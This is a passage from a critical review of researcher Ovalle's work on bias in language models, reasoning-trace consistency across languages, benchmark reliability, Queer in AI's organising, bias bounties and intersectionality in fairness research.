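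The two experiments gave conflicting results on SFT. Adding it before DPO made the written text worse in all four models, but lowered the reward figure in three of them. This may be partly because the reward measures change from the reference model. When DPO starts from an SFT model, any bias that SFT introduced is already in the reference and does not count. The figure also ignores the size of each shift. Llama 13B scored 91.53 per cent even though DPO after SFT had barely widened the gap in its text.

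The title refers to the idea that a model's original bias survives later training. To test this, Ovalle and colleagues checked whether the reference model's preference within each pair predicted which sentence later had the higher reward. The correlations were weakly positive for Llama, from 0.08 to 0.21, and zero or negative for Pythia, down to −0.37. They interpret the negative values as evidence that training corrected the bias. But the reward formula divides by the reference model's probability, which by itself pushes the correlation downwards, so the correlation could be negative even if training corrected nothing. The comparison of models with and without SFT is better evidence for the title than these correlations.

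Ovalle and colleagues recommend testing both rewards and the finished text for bias, and building tests with the communities concerned instead of just adding groups to old benchmarks. They also want developers to release the reference model, the preference data, any reward model and the training details. They acknowledge that the regard classifier may miss some kinds of bias and that other preference methods may behave differently. The study covered only English and small open models that were already old when it appeared in 2025.

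### Current chatbots

A more recent investigation tested commercial chatbots using a different measure. *Trans people framed as medical or legal issues* (Parsons, 2026) reports on 168 questions that the British outlet QueerAF put to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, using topics its readers had suggested. Of the 504 answers, 94 per cent contained at least one legal or medical term. All three chatbots mentioned biological factors when asked why some people are transgender. Chloe Turner, who researched the answers with QueerAF, argues that this supposedly neutral style treats trans lives as a matter for doctors and courts and leaves out what trans people know.

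Unlike the results in Ovalle's tests, the QueerAF figure was not compared with answers about men and women, and a single word like "biological" counts towards it whether the answer is friendly or hostile. Some of the questions were about healthcare and policy, where legal and medical terms are hard to avoid. The investigation indicates how chatbots discuss trans people in late 2026, but it cannot show whether they express less negative regard than the models Ovalle tested.

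### Does the reasoning support the answer?

After joining FAIR, Ovalle began studying how language models reason. Many models write out their steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Beg to Differ*, which first appeared on 27 December 2025, Ovalle and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning trace supports its answer. The paper calls a mismatch between the two "misalignment", a term that in AI research more often refers to a model not sharing human values.

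They gave six Llama and Qwen models multiple-choice questions, mostly on history and other factual subjects, in six languages. They processed each trace as follows:

1. A translation model turned traces in other languages into English.
2. They removed the final answer from the trace.
3. Another language model, the judge, read what remained and inferred which option it supported.
4. If this differed from the answer the model had given, or if the trace was inconclusive, the trace counted as inconsistent.

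The trace inconsistency rate is the share of such cases among roughly 65,000 traces. For the model Qwen3-32B, it was 2.16 per cent in English and 9.81 per cent in Korean. A version that reasons at greater length had lower rates, 0.91 per cent in English and 8.5 per cent in Korean.

Ovalle and colleagues conclude that traces in non-Latin scripts are at least twice as likely to be inconsistent as those in Latin scripts. The table gives simple averages over the six models, in per cent.

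| Language | Correct answers | Inconsistent traces | Inconsistent when answer was right | Inconsistent when answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Spanish | 84.7 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 12.3 |
| Ukrainian | 82.1 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 13.9 |
| Arabic | 79.7 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 18.2 |
| Hindi | 78.2 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| Korean | 79.6 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 22.5 |

Ukrainian uses the Cyrillic alphabet but scores close to Spanish, and Korean scores far above the rest. The average for non-Latin scripts is 2.3 times that for Latin ones, or 1.8 times without Korean. Across the five languages other than Korean, inconsistency rises steadily as accuracy falls, so the difficulty of the questions in each language could explain much of the pattern.

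The paper's introduction emphasises models that get the right answer for the wrong reasons. Outside Korean, that happened in fewer than 2 per cent of correct answers on average, and no more often in Ukrainian than in English. The rate was higher in Korean mostly because of world history, where 44 to 51 per cent of the traces behind correct answers counted as inconsistent, compared with less than 5 per cent in most other Korean subjects. A fault in the data, such as answer options listed in a different order in Korean and English, could produce such a jump, but the paper does not examine this possibility.

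The introduction also gives a drop in accuracy from 80 per cent for languages with more training text to 70 per cent for those with less. The average drop in the results table is much smaller, from about 83 to 81 per cent.

The judge is another weak point. Ovalle and colleagues compared it with two people who had read a sample of traces. In the 24 cases where the two people agreed, the judge chose the same answer 15 times (62.5 per cent). The judge, Llama 4 Scout, was also one of the six models under test. It appears to make a mistake in an example in the appendix, where the trace rejects the option that Africa has the lowest economic growth and argues for the one that says its growth is steady, but the judge picked the rejected option. Errors like this matter because most of the differences between languages are only a few points.

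Outside research gives some support to the idea that scripts matter. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) found that a difference in script best predicted when a model would fail to use in one language what it knows in another. But they studied failures to recall facts, and a model can recall the wrong fact and still reason consistently from it.

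Ovalle and colleagues also sorted the errors in the traces into nine types. The most common were ambiguous facts (24 per cent), unsupported claims (23 per cent) and leaps of logic (18 per cent). Winata and 17 co-authors, including Ovalle, reused these categories for questions that mix English with another language, as many bilingual people do. Mixing the languages lowered the models' scores by about 11 per cent on average.

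### SHADES and the papers of 2026

Ovalle also contributed to *SHADES* (Mitchell, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for testing language models for bias in multiple languages. It contains stereotypes from 20 regions of the world, covering several kinds of identity that people face discrimination for. The same stereotypes appear in each of 16 languages, so researchers can compare a model's responses across languages. In first tests, models reflected stereotypes in all the languages, some much more strongly than others. The dataset is mainly other people's work, as Ovalle is one of 54 authors and Margaret Mitchell is the first.

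Ovalle's other 2026 papers are about reasoning and the reliability of tests. Romanou and colleagues changed the wording or layout of questions in standard benchmarks without changing the correct answers, for instance by adding typos or extra spaces. In some models, up to half of the variation in results came from the model getting the same question right in one version and wrong in another, rather than from some questions being harder than others. A single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63 per cent of cases. Each test ran only once, so some of this variation may be chance. The finding is relevant to TANGO, where the form of a gender disclosure affected the results.

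Aggarwal and colleagues studied mathematics problems whose answers are equations, matrices or similar objects. When they removed the multiple-choice options from one set of problems, OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1 to 62.9 per cent, and a large Qwen model fell from 69.3 to 55.6. Both models had evidently used the options as clues. The paper lists its 21 authors alphabetically, so the order does not show what Ovalle contributed.

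Ovalle's 2025 CV lists their interests as trustworthy machine learning, alignment, AI safety, evaluation, social impacts, and scientific and clinical grounding. They describe their main work at FAIR as research on faithful reasoning, and report that it influenced how Meta assesses disparities in its language and image models. None of these 2026 papers is mainly about gender, but the two subjects overlap. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found that training in formal reasoning made models better at handling pronouns, though they still scored just above chance.

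## Community organising and views on who should judge AI harms

Since at least 2022, Ovalle has also worked on how to involve the people AI affects in testing it, mostly through Queer in AI, a volunteer organisation for queer people who study or build AI. In 2023, Ovalle co-wrote three papers about who should decide what counts as a harm and who should have the power to act on it.

### Queer in AI

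Queer in AI began in 2017 with an informal meetup at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. By 2023 it had about 870 members from more than 47 countries, who organised mostly on Slack. Ovalle's older CV describes them as a core organiser, a role for volunteers who have been active throughout the previous year. Core organisers train newcomers, help decide matters too private for open discussion and have considerable influence over the group's direction. The CV also lists a $50,000 Ford Foundation research grant for Queer in AI in 2023.

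*Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) describes the organisation from the inside. It won a best paper award at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Ovalle is listed first of 49 named authors, but the first 33 are alphabetical by first name, so the order does not show how much of the paper is Ovalle's work. Ovalle also may not hold every opinion in it.

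Queer in AI's organisers name three principles, one of which is decentralised organising. For its first two years it had a president and officers, but members came to think that no small group could represent queer people as a whole, and that a visible leader would attract harassment. Now anyone on the Slack workspace can follow the planning and join in. Only 4 of its 49 active channels are private, and those deal with personal information.

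Under its second principle, intersectionality, the group plans its programmes around members who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. At NeurIPS in 2021, for example, it held a discussion about queerness, caste and AI. Under the third principle, community leadership, members start and run the projects themselves. Complaints on Slack about the gender questions on conference registration forms led to a guide for conference organisers, which also covers legal names, pronoun badges and chat software that blocks words like "lesbian".

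The largest expense is a programme that helps queer students apply to graduate school. One round of applications can cost more than $1,000 in fees and tests, and some applicants cannot ask their families for help. Between 2020 and early 2023 the programme paid about $128,000 to 160 people. It requires little paperwork and does not try to judge who deserves the money. Of the 46 recipients who answered a feedback survey, 40 per cent said the aid saved them from skipping groceries or bills. Most said it let them apply to more graduate programmes, about six more on average, though this does not show whether more of them won places.

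By the end of 2022 Queer in AI had also held 13 workshops and 35 social events. On average, members rated how welcome they felt at AI conferences at 3.38 out of 5, while queer attendees of the group's own workshops rated those at 4.16. The comparison somewhat favours the workshops, since people who expect to feel unwelcome at an event tend to stay away.

The group's work on authors' names had a more lasting effect on the field. When a trans researcher changes their name, old papers and other people's citations can still show the former name and reveal that the author is trans. Queer in AI campaigned with others for publishers to correct these records, and most AI venues now have a procedure for doing so. Its members also wrote a program that checks a paper's citations against online databases and flags author lists that do not match. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main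 professional body for research on language processing, built the program into its system for final versions of papers.

In a 2021–22 survey of 252 people, 77 per cent named a lack of community as an obstacle to entering AI, and 74 per cent named a lack of role models. About 20 per cent identified as transgender. The respondents were all people Queer in AI could reach, so the figures represent its community better than queer people in AI generally.

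### Problems the organisers admit

Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the group falls short of its principles. It no longer has a president, but a hierarchy remains, with core organisers knowing more and deciding more than other members. Newcomers can find it hard to see how decisions are made. Volunteers report exhaustion and anxiety, which affect disabled and neurodivergent members most. All activities require English, meeting times suit Europe and America better than much of Asia, and the group has few contacts in countries that criminalise queer people.

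Money causes Queer in AI's sharpest conflict. In 2022 the group took in about $97,000, of which $78,000 came from corporate sponsors. Its organisers accuse some of these sponsors, which are large technology companies, of complicity in oppression. They have turned sponsors down, and in 2021 they dropped Google in a joint decision with Black in AI, losing $20,000 a year. But many members are students with little to give, so the group still depends on the industry it criticises. Payments are also highly centralised. For security reasons, only one organiser may send money through PayPal, and the head of the parent organisation, oSTEM, must send every bank transfer.

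The application programme involves another compromise. Much of its money goes to wealthy universities and testing companies whose fees the organisers want to abolish, but they decided that applicants needed the help immediately. Representation also remains difficult. In 2022 the organisers of a conference in Abu Dhabi asked Queer in AI to approve their safety measures. The group refused, partly because it did not want to speak for all queer people.

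The case study shows that a volunteer group can give people money and change publishing procedures. It is weaker evidence that such groups have made AI much more diverse, because the people who run the organisation are assessing it themselves and have no comparison with a field that lacks such groups.

### Objections to company-run bias bounties

A bias bounty is a contest in which a company invites the public to find biased behaviour in one of its systems. The company usually scores entries with a rubric it wrote in advance. Twitter held one in 2021 for its image-cropping program. Some members of Queer in AI took part and were disappointed that the rubric missed harms common among queer people.

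In *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues describe a workshop they held at FAccT in 2022 to redesign such contests. It had one three-hour session at the conference and another online. Nine teams of roughly three to five people took part, each guided by an organiser. The six teams at the conference picked an AI system, listed the ways it could harm queer people and worked out how to judge the severity of each harm. The three online teams looked for gaps in an existing classification of harms. The organisers then sorted the teams' notes into themes.

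Participants had several objections to bounties run by companies:

- If a company ranks harms by how many users report them, a small group's problems will always rank low.
- Taking part can be dangerous. Someone who submits an example from their own life may reveal that they are queer, and looking for bias means reading a lot of abuse directed at people like oneself.
- Companies have reasons not to look hard, since an audit costs money and may uncover legal liability.
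- People without technical training find it difficult to enter.
- A bounty comes after the system is already in use. It can produce suggestions for improving a hiring program, but has no place for the answer that the employer should not use one.

One team suggested that local youth centres could look after the data while technology companies supply tools, with no say in how the bounty is run. Another proposed a coalition of researchers and affected communities in which the communities could veto a system entirely. Participants also saw some value in bounties because outsiders can use them to search for problems that developers did not foresee.

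Dennler and colleagues go further and conclude that bounties cannot be effective unless the communities concerned own them. Their evidence is thin. All nine teams discussed harms to queer people, but by the organisers' count only two discussed ownership and incentives, and three discussed whether bounties work. Nobody ran a community-owned bounty to see if it found more harms or led to better repairs, and one team wondered whether such a bounty would reproduce the same power structures. All the participants were attending an academic conference in English, and the organisers did not record how many were LGBTQ.

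The objection about late timing does not depend on how many teams raised it. A company that writes the rubric can leave out the answers it least wants to hear, even if it scores the rest honestly. But that is an argument for giving outsiders a say over the rules, which a company could do without handing over the whole contest. Ovalle also worked on testing inside a company, beginning the work that led to TANGO at Amazon that same summer.

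### Intersectionality and subgroup fairness

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in work on how anti-discrimination law overlooked Black women. Fairness researchers later borrowed it, usually to mean checking a model's results for combinations of groups, such as Black women, as well as for women and Black people separately. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), by Ovalle, Subramonian, Vagrant Gautam, Gilbert Gee and Chang, argues that this practice considers overlapping groups but leaves out most of the original idea. Gee, a public health researcher, was the only social scientist among the five.

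They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", collected 75 relevant papers and kept the 30 that appeared in AI venues. They then assessed each one using questions based on six ideas that the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge treat as central to intersectionality. They counted a paper as engaging with an idea if it answered at least one of the three or four questions about that idea.

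| Idea | What it asks of a fairness paper | Papers engaging with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Deal with overlapping identities, needs and pressures | 97 |
| Social inequality | Treat inequality as something with social and historical roots | 83 |
| Social justice | Aim to change the inequality it finds | 83 |
| Relationality | Connect research decisions, social structures and the people affected | 60 |
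| Social context | Say where the work comes from and how that shaped it | 57 |
| Power | Consider who makes the decisions and whom they affect | 53 |

Ovalle and colleagues find it suspicious that so many papers aim at justice while so few discuss power. The test was also lenient, since 60 per cent of papers answered at least one question about relationality but only 7 per cent answered three or more. Of the papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, 64 per cent discussed power, compared with 25 per cent of those that cited none, though the second group had only eight papers.

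Ovalle and colleagues give several examples of how a focus on subgroups can overlook power. Some researchers test their methods on programs that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. A developer can make such a program equally accurate for every combination of race and gender, but the records it relies on still reflect whom the police chose to stop and arrest. Equal accuracy also doesn't settle whether a court should use the program at all. They criticise papers that locate power inside the AI system and overlook that people chose its purpose, and praise one in which Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe ask who gets to choose what an algorithm optimises.

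Another example is a method for groups with little data, which estimates results for Black women from the larger amounts of data on white women and Black men. The method assumes that what happens to Black women can be worked out from what happens to the other two groups, and Crenshaw argued that it often cannot. Ovalle and colleagues object when researchers fail to state this social assumption, not to the statistics themselves.

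There is still a good case for subgroup metrics. In a 2018 paper that Ovalle and colleagues quote, Jack Fitzsimons, Michael Osborne and Stephen Roberts pointed out that a model can treat people equally by race and by gender but unequally by a combination of the two. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a loan, and a model approves 80 Black men, 20 Black women, 20 white men and 80 white women. The approval rate is 50 per cent for men, for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants, so checking race and gender separately would reveal no disparity. Only a check on the combined groups would show that the model approves Black men four times as often as Black women.

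A metric like this can reveal a disparity nobody suspected and show whether a repair worked, but it cannot explain the disparity, and it becomes unreliable as groups get smaller. The kind of analysis that Ovalle and colleagues want can explain why a group fares badly and help people judge whether the system should exist, but it produces no number for comparing two versions of a model. They say they do not reject subgroup fairness outright. Ovalle had used something close to it a year earlier in SLOGAN, the tool for auditing hospital predictions.

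Their recommendations are mostly about how researchers work. They recommend that researchers write down their design choices at the start of a project, explain the social assumptions behind their statistics, and read and cite the scholarship they borrow from. They also caution researchers against assuming that a system that meets a legal standard is fair to the people it affects. They want managers to allow time for this work and peer reviewers to insist on accurate citation. Finally, they ask researchers to value and invest in the knowledge of communities harmed by AI, which is close to the bounty workshop's conclusion.

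The review assesses only what researchers wrote, and a paper that never mentions power may still describe a useful method. Three people assessed 11 of the papers and agreed fairly well, but some of the other 19 had only one reader. Ovalle and colleagues also don't test whether projects that follow their advice produce fairer systems. The review does show that much of this literature used "intersectionality" more narrowly than its originators did. In the dissertation, Ovalle applied the framework to developers' gender-bias benchmarks, where the neglect of transgender and nonbinary people is easier to check.

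### TrustNLP and policy work

Ovalle also organised events for researchers outside the queer community. They co-organised TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing, in 2023 and 2024. Their author page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research in the field, lists them as first editor of the proceedings in both years. Their co-editors were Chang, Yang Trista Cao and four researchers who also worked with Ovalle on the Amazon tokenization study: Ninareh Mehrabi, Aram Galstyan, Jwala Dhamala and Rahul Gupta. In 2024 Ovalle also helped edit the proceedings of a workshop for student researchers. Both CVs list them as a mentor for the Deep Learning Indaba, an organisation for machine learning in Africa.

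According to Ovalle's 2025 CV, they consulted for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body that advises governments, from February 2023 to June 2024. They analysed policies on responsible AI, looked for gaps in how the policies addressed detecting and reducing bias, and recommended ways to build equality into machine learning systems. Their contributions appear in a "2025 OECD AI Policy Report", according to the CV.

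Two organisations in Montreal, Mila and CEIMIA, released *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 26 November 2024 as a GPAI project, according to Research ICT Africa's *Mila, CEIMIA and GPAI launch report and policy guide on gender equality* (2024). The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, put the report online in May 2025. The report carries a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the OECD, GPAI or their member countries.

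The report is meant to help governments and others make AI fairer to women and marginalised groups. It calls for strong regulation to prevent discrimination throughout a system's development and use, and for more diversity among the people who build AI and make policy about it. A separate guide explains how to put the recommendations into practice. "Substantive equality" usually means equality in people's actual circumstances rather than identical treatment under the rules. The idea fits the argument of the intersectionality review, but the report was produced jointly and its proposals are not a record of Ovalle's own views.

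### Ovalle's own statements

Ovalle's own views are clearest in a July 2023 interview with the IEEE Computer Society, where they defined equity, diversity and inclusion as "distributing power to those historically marginalized". In research, they apply this to the choice of task, method, measure and groups to compare, since each choice is a use of power. Among colleagues, it can be as simple as a person who already has a job lined up referring a recruiter to someone else.

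Ovalle said that powerful academics had tried to block them from opportunities. They also said that colleagues on a project Ovalle led had turned to a male-assigned co-author for direction, even when he only repeated what Ovalle had just said. Ovalle blamed the individuals involved less than a system that rewards people for publishing and concentrating power.

Ovalle's most specific proposal is that universities count the attrition rate of students of colour in a professor's laboratory towards promotion and tenure. Departments often count how many students from underrepresented groups they recruit, but Ovalle wants them to pay attention to how many leave. The proposal would give professors a reason to look after the students they have, but the rate would be hard to interpret. If one of four students of colour in a laboratory left for family reasons, the rate would be 25 per cent. Professors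 could also lower the rate by not admitting students who seem likely to struggle, so universities would need to track recruitment as well.

Ovalle also said that describing their experiences is work for marginalised people, and that those who ask them to do it should give them something in return, such as money or guaranteed exposure. The 2021 survey of non-binary people that Ovalle co-wrote did not pay respondents, and participants in the bounty workshop were volunteers. Both took place before the interview.

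Ovalle said that governments deciding whom to protect from AI, and how far, "must look to historically marginalized communities" for the answer, because research had repeatedly found AI systems spreading hostile attitudes towards these communities or leaving them out. Ovalle did not endorse a particular law.

Ovalle has continued to speak on these subjects. In February 2024 they gave a talk in Spanish on queer voices in language technology to a Latin American research network. The programme for NeurIPS's *Queer in AI* workshop lists them on a panel about participatory AI and data governance on 11 December 2024, and in January 2025 they spoke in Equatorial Guinea about how AI reflects and shapes society. The titles give the topics but not what Ovalle argued. Their 2025 CV lists AI safety as a research interest, but they don't state a position on catastrophic risk from AI there or in the interview.
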